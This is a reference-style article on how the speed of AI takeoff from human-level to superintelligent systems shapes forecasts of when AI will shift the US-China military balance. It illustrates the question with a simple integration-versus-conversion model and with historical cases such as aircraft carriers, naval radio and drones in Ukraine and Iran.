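# Takeoff speed in forecasts of when AI will shift the military balance

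## What takeoff speed and the military balance mean

Takeoff speed is the pace at which artificial intelligence goes from matching skilled people to far surpassing them. The idea developed in debates about AI safety, where the concern was how much time people would have to notice a dangerous system and correct it. It matters to military forecasters because armed forces need years to buy new equipment, train units on it and work out how to fight with it. If AI stays near human level for a decade, they can do all of that with human-level AI, and rivals will gain or lose ground depending on how well they do it. If AI goes from human level to something far stronger within months, the stronger systems will arrive while most units still fight with what they had before. A forecast of when AI will change the balance between great powers such as the United States and China therefore depends on a view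 about takeoff speed, which forecasters often leave unstated.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the takeoff interval

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work a skilled person can do. A program that writes excellent software but cannot plan a supply convoy is not AGI. A system would qualify if it could do the desk work of both a programmer and a convoy planner, and learn a new job about as well as a competent newcomer. The definition does not include physical work, so an AGI could design a missile without being able to assemble one.

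Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess engines don't qualify, because they do only one thing. "Far better" is hard to pin down. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, suggests on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people look at physical technology instead, and count how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in one calendar year. By that measure, a system that gave its owner a century of progress in engines and sensors within twelve months would clearly be superintelligent.

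The takeoff interval is the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. If a laboratory reaches the first in January 2030 and the second in July 2031, the interval is eighteen months. Published figures rarely use exactly these end points. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, also uses an interval of eighteen months, which it takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But that interval starts with an "Automated Coder", which automates machine-learning engineering and may arrive well before AI can do all skilled cognitive work. It ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, which may still fall short of superintelligence. The figure also assumes that the laboratory runs at full speed, with half its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety.

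The estimated length of takeoff can change a good deal depending on the start and end points. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at about 50 percent, counting from AI that can do 20 percent of the world economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. When he counted the share of AI research tasks instead, the chance fell to about 30 percent, though his picture of the future was the same. Loose definitions can also distort the interval. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder system in mind, which makes their takeoff look longer than it would from a stricter starting point.

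### The military terms

The military balance is the relative ability of rival states to win or deter a war against each other. Across the Taiwan Strait, for example, it depends on whether China could land and supply an invasion force faster than Taiwan, the United States and their partners could sink it, and on what each government believes about that. Because the balance is relative, it may hardly change if both sides adopt equally good AI for finding targets, even though both become more dangerous.

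A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough for one actor to dominate all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, defined it as "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from that phrase. Few real cases come close. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's superiority over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had crushing superiority on the battlefield, but over one state without nuclear weapons, and it did not give the United States such power over the Soviet Union or China.

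The early American monopoly on atomic bombs is a better test of the definition. When Katja Grace (2014) put Bostrom's concept to an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while rebuilding its small stock of weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle this counterfactual, but the answer depends on how many bombs the United States had and how fast it could make more, not only on its having the superior technology.

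A country could also become dominant without using military force. Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could do this by outgrowing everyone else's economy, provided it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others copying its technology.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Missile submarines are the standard example, because a single submarine at sea could still retaliate after an enemy had destroyed every silo and bomber base in a country. This is why a state that would lose every conventional battle can still deter its attacker, and why a large lead in conventional forces falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. Whether superintelligence could remove that protection, for instance by tracking the submarines, is disputed.

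### What "slow" and "fast" mean

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, Grace explains that the speed matters because it affects which responses are feasible. Governments could negotiate a treaty during a thirty-year takeoff but could do almost nothing during a thirty-hour one. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

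Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test in 2018 that does not mention human-level AI. As AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, records it, a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano chose output as an indicator of other large effects, including military advantages.

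A takeoff can pass this test for "slow" and still be very quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a simple model in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output grows by a fixed multiple each year. If AI output grows 2.5 times a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI already produces twice as much as humans. Total output has nearly tripled over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows fourfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as humans. Total output has then risen by only half over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. In this model, a takeoff counts as slow if AI output grows less than roughly threefold a year.

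Other authors use the words differently. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in the French centre's AI safety textbook, uses "slow" for improvement over months or years, which Bostrom called moderate. Cotra describes a "slow" view in which the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated.

| Whose usage | What it measures | "Slow" | "Fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Decades or centuries | Minutes to days |
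| Christiano | Growth of world output | A four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling | The one-year doubling comes first |
| CeSIA | How quickly AI abilities improve | Months or years | Days or even hours |
| Planned Obsolescence | Progress in physical technology once AI automates science | Transformation within a few years | Months of AI improving AI, then centuries of progress in months or less |

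Most of these "slow" takeoffs are short compared with the time it takes to field a major weapon. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that America's costliest weapon programmes take just over 12 years on average from their start to their first usable capability. The 43 programmes that had already reached that point took 11 years on average. Reaching it typically means only that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026, GAO repeats the 12-year average and judges it too slow to keep up with the technology. Software and small drones can be fielded faster than ships and missiles, and the Pentagon has a quicker route meant to take no more than five years. Still, if a major programme started on the day human-level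 AI appeared and ran at the average pace, a four-year "slow" takeoff would end a third of the way through the programme.

From here on, "slow takeoff" therefore means an interval of several years or more, and "fast takeoff" means an interval of about a year or less. Each use includes the number of years.

### Speed, continuity and arrival date

People also use "slow" to mean smooth. A continuous takeoff follows a trend that observers could have extrapolated, while a discontinuous one breaks from it. CeSIA describes continuity as a measure of surprise. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuous jump in explosive power, while computer chips improved along a fairly steady curve. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to conflating the two meanings, and its author weakly expects smooth takeoffs to take less calendar time on average.

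Bostrom's own model shows how smooth growth can be quick. He defined the rate of change in a system's intelligence as optimization power (the effort put into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Past a point he called crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. If this effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence *I*, as *cI*, and recalcitrance *R* stays constant, intelligence grows at a rate of *cI/R*, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69*R/c*. Along this smooth curve, intelligence rises a thousandfold in ten months if the doubling time is one month, and in twenty years if it is two years. Much of the disagreement about the length of the interval is about whether recalcitrance would stay constant.

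Conversely, AI could stay near human level for twelve years and then surpass the best experts within a month because of one new method. Armed forces would have had plenty of time with human-level systems but very little warning of the jump. The length of the interval determines how much they can build, and the continuity of progress affects how well they can predict when the interval will end.

The arrival date of human-level AI is a third, separate quantity. Suppose one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence ten years later, while another expects human-level AI at the start of 2037 and superintelligence six months later. They disagree by about nine years over human-level AI but by only about a year over superintelligence. The date and the interval tend to move together because, as Cotra notes, whatever slows AI research after human level probably slows it before.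 But many people expect an early date and a long interval. Cotra suspects that many people with short timelines are not especially worried because they expect AGI to affect the physical world very gradually.

The two forecasts differ most in what armed forces will have when superintelligence arrives. In the first, they have had ten years to work human-level AI into planning staffs, factories, drones and doctrine, and the state that did this best is probably already ahead. In the second, they have had six months, and most of them have the weapons of the mid-2030s and whatever weaker AI they had already adopted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, gives some reason to think this contrast is too sharp, because in many versions of the takeoff model it discusses, the world changes a great deal before AI reaches full human level. It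 also warns that the acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before much of the economy has felt it, in which case armies might have almost nothing new.

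## How the interval changes a forecast date

A longer takeoff does not always delay the shift in the military balance. The shift comes when a state either finishes working human-level AI into its forces or reaches superintelligence and turns that into some new capability, whichever happens first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, allow for either coming first. They write that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt, or much faster through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and its abilities grow rapidly.

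### A simple model

Count time in years from the arrival of human-level AI. The integration lag, *L*, is the time armed forces need to turn human-level AI into changed equipment, units and doctrine at scale. The takeoff interval is *G*. The conversion time, *W*, is the time from superintelligence to a fielded capability large enough to shift the balance. The balance then shifts at

min(*L*, *G + W*),

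meaning whichever of the two dates comes first. The model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are round assumptions, not estimates.

Because the earlier date counts, the interval matters only while *G + W* is less than *L*. If integration takes eight years and conversion takes three, the interval matters only while *G* is less than five years.

| Interval *G* | Superintelligence route, *G* + 3 | Integration route | Balance shifts | Integration complete when superintelligence arrives |
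|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | Year 3.5 | Year 8 | Year 3.5 | 6% |
| 2 years | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 5 | 25% |
| 5 years | Year 8 | Year 8 | Year 8 | 63% |
| 6 years | Year 9 | Year 8 | Year 8 | 75% |

Each extra year of takeoff delays the shift by a year, up to a takeoff of five years. Beyond that, a slower takeoff doesn't change the date, because integration finishes first. A forecaster who expects a six-year takeoff should therefore give the same date as one who expects a twenty-year takeoff, if they agree about *L* and *W*.

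The last column is *G/L*, which assumes that integration proceeds at a steady pace. After a six-month takeoff, forces have done about a sixteenth of the integration work when superintelligence arrives, perhaps some pilot units and the easier parts of staff work. Integration continues during the three years of conversion, but it is only 44 percent complete when the new capability reaches the field in year 3.5. If adoption starts slowly and speeds up later, forces would have even less in place.

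A long conversion time can cancel the effect of a fast takeoff. If *W* is ten years, a six-month takeoff leads to a superintelligent capability in year 10.5, so integration still sets the date at year 8. The threshold *L − W* is negative, so no interval can bring the shift forward. Two forecasters who disagree about takeoff speed can therefore still give the same date.

A forecaster who expects a slower takeoff can also have the earlier date. Suppose one forecaster expects a six-year takeoff but thinks armed forces can integrate human-level AI in three years, so the balance shifts in year 3. Another expects a six-month takeoff, with *L* at eight years and *W* at three, so the balance shifts in year 3.5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the American research organisation RAND, treats the speed of capability gains and the speed of their spread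 as separate questions, and notes that the two could diverge.

Published views about the inputs vary so widely that the threshold could fall almost anywhere. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of an interview, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that a superintelligent system might need between six months and twenty years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. He is talking about civilian work, such as running a company, but if *W* covered the same range, the threshold would run from 7.5 years down to well below zero. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives one reason not to assume that a short takeoff brings a short conversion. If the new capability needs physical innovation, someone still has to run the experiments, so a forecaster who expects a fast result has to explain how those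 experiments could finish quickly.

One contributor to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) thinks that takeoffs of five years or more become quite unlikely once AI also speeds up hardware research. He uses the project's own start and end points, so his interval is not exactly *G*. If *G* were similar, though, it would nearly always affect the date when *L* is eight and *W* is three.

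### When conversion depends on integration

For many capabilities, conversion time probably depends on the state of the armed forces, rather than being a fixed three years as assumed so far. A force that already has networked sensors, automated factories and officers used to working with AI has less to build when a superintelligent system designs something new. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists the difficulty of fitting a novel weapon into existing military infrastructure among the reasons intelligence alone may not quickly become military power.

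To include this, let conversion take five years if integration has not begun and one year if it is complete:

*W* = 5 − 4(*G/L*).

With *L* at eight years, this becomes *W* = 5 − 0.5*G*, and the superintelligence route finishes in year

*G + W* = 5 + 0.5*G*.

The interval now has half its earlier effect. Each extra year of takeoff still delays superintelligence by a year, but it also lets forces complete another eighth of their integration, which saves half a year of conversion. A six-month takeoff puts the shift in year 5.25, and a two-year takeoff puts it in year 6. These dates are nine months apart, compared with a year and a half in the earlier version. The threshold also rises from five years to six.

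The strength of the link depends on the capability. Pimpale notes that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, while cyberweapons need only a computer. If a superintelligent system could disable an enemy's logistics software, its effect might depend little on whether its owner had retrained its infantry. For that kind of capability, a fixed *W* is closer to the truth, and a short one is more plausible.

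Superintelligence might also help armed forces finish integrating the older systems. Suppose it doubles the pace of the remaining integration. After a six-year takeoff, forces have two years of work left, which they now finish in one, so the balance shifts in year 7 instead of year 8. Slowing takeoff beyond five years then still delays the shift, until takeoff is so slow that integration finishes before superintelligence arrives. The flat part of the original model therefore depends on integration continuing at the old pace.

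### Why an average date misleads

Now suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance to a six-month takeoff and a 70 percent chance to a six-year one, and goes back to the first version, with *L* at eight years and *W* fixed at three. The balance shifts in year 3.5 in the first case and in year 8 in the second. The mean is

0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.65.

A defence ministry that planned for a shift in year 6.65 would be about three years late if takeoff were fast and more than a year early if it were slow.

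The median is year 8, which leaves out the early case. A small change in the forecaster's opinion can also move the median by years. If she raised the chance of a six-month takeoff from 49 to 51 percent, it would jump from year 8 to year 3.5.

Averaging the intervals first and then using the formula gives another wrong answer. The mean interval is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.35 years, which puts the shift in year 7.35, later than the mean of the two dates. A long interval can raise the average interval without limit, but it cannot push the shift past year 8. The problem is most severe when a forecaster thinks superintelligence may never arrive. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that if AGI may never come, its mean date is infinite or undefined, and the same would be true of the mean interval. The shift date would still have a mean, since integration caps it at year 8,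 but that mean would fall between the dates for the two cases, as before.

Reporting a range helps in some situations, but when a forecast has two separate peaks, the clearest report gives both dates with their probabilities. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarising its survey of AI researchers with the years by which they give full automation a 20 percent and an 80 percent chance, 2048 and 2103, rather than the median alone. For the forecast here, the same rule gives year 3.5 to year 8. That range contains the early case, but it also suggests that year 5 or 6 is likely, which the forecaster does not believe. If she gave the six-month takeoff only a 15 percent chance, the rule would give year 8 at both ends and drop the early case.

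Forecasting the calendar year of the shift adds more uncertainty, because it also depends on when human-level AI will arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the single most likely year but gives only a 27 percent chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His milestone is somewhat harder than human-level AI, but if human-level AI arrived in his median year, the shift would come in mid-2033 with a six-month takeoff and in 2038 with a six-year one.

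His uncertainty about arrival covers more than twenty years. With *L* at eight and *W* at three, the interval can change the shift date by at most five years. The arrival date therefore matters more than takeoff to someone who wants only the calendar year. The interval matters more to someone deciding what to buy, because it determines whether forces will have eight years or three and a half between the first human-level systems and the shift.

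Kokotajlo's forecast gives the next American presidential term a 35 percent chance, more than any other term. Ord thinks planners would be wrong to act as if that outcome were certain, because they would have no hedge against an earlier arrival and could not make use of a later one. In the example here, a ministry might order ships that take seven years to build because year 8 is the most likely date. It would then have little to fall back on if the balance shifted in year 3.5. RAND's survey recommends using forecasts as military planners use contingencies, by working out what each plausible case would require without waiting for agreement on its probability.

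### How long a lead lasts

The formula gives the date of the shift but not how long the leader's advantage lasts. That depends partly on the lead, *D*, which is how many years after the leader the second state reaches the same level of AI. If both states take *W* years to convert superintelligence into military capability, the leader fields its capability in year *G + W* and the rival fields an equivalent one in year *G + W + D*. The leader's capability therefore goes unmatched for *D* years. With a six-month takeoff, a three-year conversion and a six-month lead, it is unmatched from year 3.5 to year 4.

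Small differences in conversion time can cancel a lead of that size. If the rival converts in two and a half years instead of three, it fields its capability at the same time as the leader. In general, the unmatched period lasts *D* plus the rival's conversion time minus the leader's. A forecaster who expects a lead of a few months therefore needs to know both sides' conversion times to within a few months, and there is no obvious way to estimate them that precisely.

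The lead also depends on whether the leader keeps advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock* separates the calendar lag (the time since the leader was where the follower is now) from the catch-up time (how long the leader could stop and still be ahead). In its illustrative scenario, the lag is six months but the catch-up time is twelve, because the follower gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas spreading from the leader, and fewer of these remain to copy as the gap closes. The model's numbers are assumptions, but the mechanism suggests that *D* could be longer than the present lag if the leader stopped on reaching superintelligence.

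In its update, the AI Futures Project puts the best Chinese systems about four months behind the American frontier on a composite benchmark, and it suspects that the true gap is larger. Ord says that under steady progress a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind, but that year covers much more progress if AI research accelerates. This is one reason the length of a lead is not enough to judge it. Delaney similarly argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the gap in capabilities is what counts, and that there is no discrete threshold for superintelligence at which arriving a week earlier brings supremacy.

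If integration sets the date, the lead in AI matters less than the difference between the two sides' adoption speeds. Suppose both states need eight years to integrate AI, and the second gets human-level AI six months after the first. The first stays ahead by only about 6 percent of the process, so its forces may be very different by year 8 without the balance having moved much. In this case, *L* is the time by which integration could shift the balance, but a shift still requires one side to integrate AI faster or better.

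If the second state starts six months late but integrates in six years instead of eight, it draws level in year 2 and finishes in year 6.5, when the first state is 81 percent done. The country that reached human-level AI second has the better-integrated force from year 2 to year 8. Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider this possibility in *The Manhattan Trap*, suggesting that a state might gain an advantage from AGI by spreading it through its economy rather than by developing it first. They think a decisive military advantage from superintelligence would need a very rapid leap, because rivals could keep rough parity during gradual progress.

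### What the model leaves out

The model's largest simplification is that the balance shifts on a single date. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI may progress so continuously that no single step gives a decisive advantage, and that military strength may still depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. The balance could also shift before integration is complete. If it shifts when forces are halfway through, the integration date in the example falls from year 8 to year 4 and the threshold for *G* falls from five years to one. A forecaster using the model therefore has to decide how much integration counts as a shift, and that choice can matter as much as takeoff speed.

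The model also treats *L*, *G* and *D* as independent, although each may affect the others. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates two rival economies in which better AI leads to wider deployment, deployment generates lessons that improve the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Depending on the strength of these feedbacks, an early lead either fades or grows until the rival can no longer compete. Sytsma finds that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for the lead to grow this large. The paper covers economic dominance, not war, but the same feedbacks could turn a small difference in adoption speed into a large one, which the steady rates used here would not capture. The feedbacks could also shorten *G* for the state that deploys its systems most widely.

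Rivals can also change *D* and *G*. A second state could cut *D* to almost nothing by stealing a model's weights (its learned parameters), provided it had the chips and expertise to run the model. Sabotage affects *G*. Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that a rival's attacks, or the threat of them, will slow AI development by at least six months. A six-month delay moves the shift by six months if the takeoff interval is below the threshold, but has no effect on the date if the interval is above it.

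Governments could also agree to lengthen the interval. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. If a five-year pause stretched a six-month takeoff to five and a half years, and armed forces kept integrating the AI they already had, the shift would move from year 3.5 to year 8. That four-and-a-half-year delay is shorter than the pause because integration would finish six months before a superintelligent capability could be fielded.

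## The case that military integration sets the date

Many scholars of military innovation expect armed forces to take years to absorb AI, and the balance between great powers to shift no faster than that. In the terms of the earlier model, they expect *L* to be shorter than *G + W*. They reason from how armies and navies adopted radio, aircraft and tanks. The inventor often gained little, and the advantage went later to whichever state had bought the technology in quantity, taught people to use it and changed how it fought. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists, reason similarly about AGI. They doubt that it is a clear threshold, and they expect AI's effects to depend on its long-term spread, not on sudden breakthroughs.

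### Why integration takes years

If a company offered an army a human-level system that plans supply convoys as well as a good staff officer, the army would first have to buy it. Major American weapon programmes take about 12 years, and smaller items can also be slow. GAO found in 2026 that the US Army still had no usable augmented-reality headset for infantry after three acquisition efforts in eight years. The Pentagon has a five-year route, but some programmes started on it with technologies that GAO judged to need more time. Software can arrive much faster. The Pentagon now wants commercial AI models in use within thirty days of public release, as Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute notes in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute.

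The army then has to find out whether the planner works when an enemy is trying to fool it with forged fuel reports or jammed position signals, which a civilian haulage company doesn't face. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the national security site The Cipher Brief in 2026 that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is getting from a prototype to trusted operational use, where he thinks most AI programmes get stuck.

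The planner also needs data, such as how much fuel each depot holds, which may be spread across several systems that don't exchange information. Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue in *From Data to Victory* that militaries are wrong to race to deploy AI, and should instead compete to collect and process data, build models on it and put those models into military systems. Most military AI also works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut, according to The Cipher Brief. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to build systems that keep working when communications fail, but it is at an early stage.

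Officers have to learn when to trust the planner and when to overrule it, and the army needs specialists who understand both convoys and models. Dotterrer was in the first group of officers the US Army trained for this work. These officers spend about four years in graduate school and a technical posting, and by then it is largely too late for them to take the jobs that lead to promotion. They do worse at promotion boards than the Army as a whole, although the programme draws some of the Army's most academically competitive officers.

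Doctrine, an armed force's agreed way of fighting, can lag behind equipment by years. Paul Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, gives an example in his Foreign Affairs essay *Losing the War of the Future*. In 1943, three years after German tanks broke through France, the commander of US Army Ground Forces still argued that the proper job of tanks was to support infantry.

The last step is reorganisation. A convoy plan that takes seconds to write helps little if it then needs approval from five offices. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes smaller staffs built around AI to replace an American staff system that still follows a 200-year-old Napoleonic model. Such changes take authority away from people who have it. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate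 it fully. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) attributes the delay to senior officers, who saw radio as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

An army can work on several of these steps at once, but it can't write good doctrine for equipment that nobody has trained with. Speeding up one step therefore shortens the process less than it seems to. Suppose the whole process takes eight years, including one year to choose and install the model. Cutting that year to thirty days still leaves an integration lag of just over seven years.

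### Why adopters gain more than inventors

Horowitz (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that military integration should decide who benefits from AI. He classes AI as an enabling technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, because people can build it into almost anything. In the Battle of France in 1940, both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans combined them better. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together to move forces quickly.

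Horowitz's adoption capacity theory holds that an innovation is harder to adopt when it is expensive or disrupts the organisation. Large aircraft carriers are so expensive that only rich states have them. Established powers can handle disruption worse than newcomers, because their senior people owe their status to the old way of fighting. Project Maven, which uses algorithms to analyse drone video, was fairly easy for the Pentagon to accept because it threatened no prestigious job. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it without a pilot, was harder to accept, and the US Navy instead chose to buy a refuelling drone to support its crewed aircraft.

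Horowitz leaves open how evenly the gains will spread. If military AI comes mostly from commercial products, many states will get it quickly and the gap between them may narrow. If the important systems are purely military, such as software that runs a whole battle, the first state to build them could stay ahead for longer.

Ding and Dafoe doubt that AI's commercial origins will even out military power. They argue that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw engineers as well as equipment from a strong civilian industry in it. Russia pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to keep up with Britain in using electricity for war. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity output per person until 1930.

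Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless telegraphy by 1900, and the German air force had a complete set of radio equipment by 1938. Submarines, which have far fewer uses, spread faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. If AI is more like electricity than like submarines, a forecaster should expect some branches of an armed force to adopt it decades after others.

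### The aircraft carrier, 1918 to 1944

Horowitz and Scharre both use the aircraft carrier as an example of an inventor falling behind. Britain commissioned HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flush deck, in September 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and it wanted carriers mainly for aircraft to spot targets for its battleships. Earlier in 1918, the government had given naval aviation to the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not regain full control of its carrier aircraft until 1939.

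The United States and Japan both commissioned their first carriers in 1922. In an exercise in January 1929, the American carrier *Saratoga* left the battleships behind and launched a mock raid on the Panama Canal. Japan went further in April 1941 by grouping its main carriers into a single striking force. Six of them attacked Pearl Harbor that December, 23 years after *Argus* entered service. Six months later, at Midway, American carrier aircraft sank four of the six. By the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, the United States had fifteen carriers against Japan's nine.

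So the advantage passed from Britain to Japan and then to the United States, even though Britain had the first carrier. The 23 years overstate the organisational delay, though. The aircraft of 1918 could not have sunk a fleet at anchor, so part of the wait was for better engines and heavier bombs. Money was also short for much of the period. Britain did learn some of what carriers could do. In November 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor, its carrier biplanes crippled Italian battleships in the harbour at Taranto.

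### Drones in Ukraine and Iran

Small drones have spread much faster than carriers did. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By June 2026, according to Scharre, Ukraine was making four million drones a year, and drones had replaced artillery as the cause of most Russian casualties. The US Army was acquiring only 50,000, although the American economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's. The Pentagon launched its Replicator initiative in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, but it produced only hundreds.

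Both countries had access to the technology, so something else must explain the difference. Ukraine was fighting for survival, while American industry was used to building expensive weapons in small numbers, and the Pentagon did not want to rely on the Chinese firm that dominates the market for small drones. The United States can move quickly when its leaders insist. It took years to invest seriously in armoured vehicles to protect troops from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but after the defence secretary made them a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 in about eighteen months. A forecaster who treats *L* as fixed therefore assumes that no threat will make a government move faster.

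The Iran conflict of 2026 tested a stronger force that had been slow to adapt. In 39 days from 28 February, the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes, while Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. An Iranian Shahed drone costs about $35,000 and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million, so stopping a Shahed with a Patriot costs the defender more than a hundred times what the attacker spent. The United States used up roughly half of its Patriot missiles. Scharre concludes that drones and AI are reducing the United States' advantage over weaker adversaries. His own account supports this only in part, because Iranian missiles, a much older technology, caused the most serious aircraft losses he lists, which were the loss of an early-warning plane and damage to five tankers.

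Both wars are also weak evidence about how long militaries would take to absorb human-level AI. Most of today's drones have a remote pilot or follow simple waypoints, and a soldier can use one without a change to the staff above him. Scharre expects swarms of cooperating drones to need a different command structure, and the slower steps of integration begin with that change. In Ukraine, drones have made it hard for either side to mass its forces. Both armies changed how they fight within four years, but the balance between them changed less.

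### Four competitions

Cheap drones raise the question of how different an AI-equipped force would have to be. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) address this by dividing war into four contests and asking what happens to each when human brainpower is no longer scarce.

The contest between quantity and quality has the clearest arithmetic. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a summary of the report, gives the example of 300 superb autonomous fighters against 950 simpler ones. Under Lanchester's square law, an equation for battles of attrition, a force's strength is the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. If each superb fighter is nine times as lethal, the two strengths are

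9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500,

and the larger force wins with about 300 aircraft left. AI makes this affordable, because robotic aircraft need no cockpits or trained pilots. The RAND team estimates that one costs 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter. At those prices, the 950 would cost about as much as 200 J-20s.

The square law assumes that every aircraft can attack any enemy aircraft. If the battle breaks up into separate duels, each side's strength is the quality of its aircraft times their number. The superb fighters then have a strength of 2,700 against 950 and win easily. The argument for large numbers of cheap aircraft therefore depends on whether they can find enemy aircraft and concentrate their attacks.

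The second contest is between hiding and finding. AI can combine satellite images, radar and radio intercepts faster than any analyst, but it can also coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. The RAND team points out that combining sensor data is one of a class of problems, called NP-hard, that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. This is weaker support than it seems, because a commander needs only a good guess most of the time. Their better reason is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information that nobody has collected.

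Missing information also shapes the third contest, between central and dispersed command. The RAND team thinks senior leaders will probably go on setting objectives while local units choose how to reach them, because headquarters and forward units each know things the other doesn't. It expects AI to favour neither a single brilliant headquarters nor swarms that decide everything for themselves. In the fourth contest, between cyber attack and defence, AI could help defenders by writing software with fewer flaws, but an attacker who took over the AI that guards a network would control the network.

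Most of these findings call for a different kind of force. The US military would have to buy more machines that it expects to lose and spend more on deception. The RAND team thinks this change will be at least as hard organisationally as technically, and that the side that manages it best may gain the advantage. Their framework is preliminary and does not estimate how many years the change would take, but it suggests that adding AI to an existing force is the quicker and less useful part of integration.

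### What a lead of a few months is worth

If integration takes years, a short lead in AI models should matter little, as The Cipher Brief argued in 2026. It put the best open Chinese models roughly three to six months behind the American frontier, or closer to seven on a broader estimate, and called such a lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms. Dotterrer agrees that algorithms spread too fast for anyone to keep them to themselves. He thinks the lasting differences are in computing power, skilled people and the speed of fielding, and that China has built its institutions to move commercial technology into military use quickly. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) identifies integration as the key to "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for building AI into the whole force.

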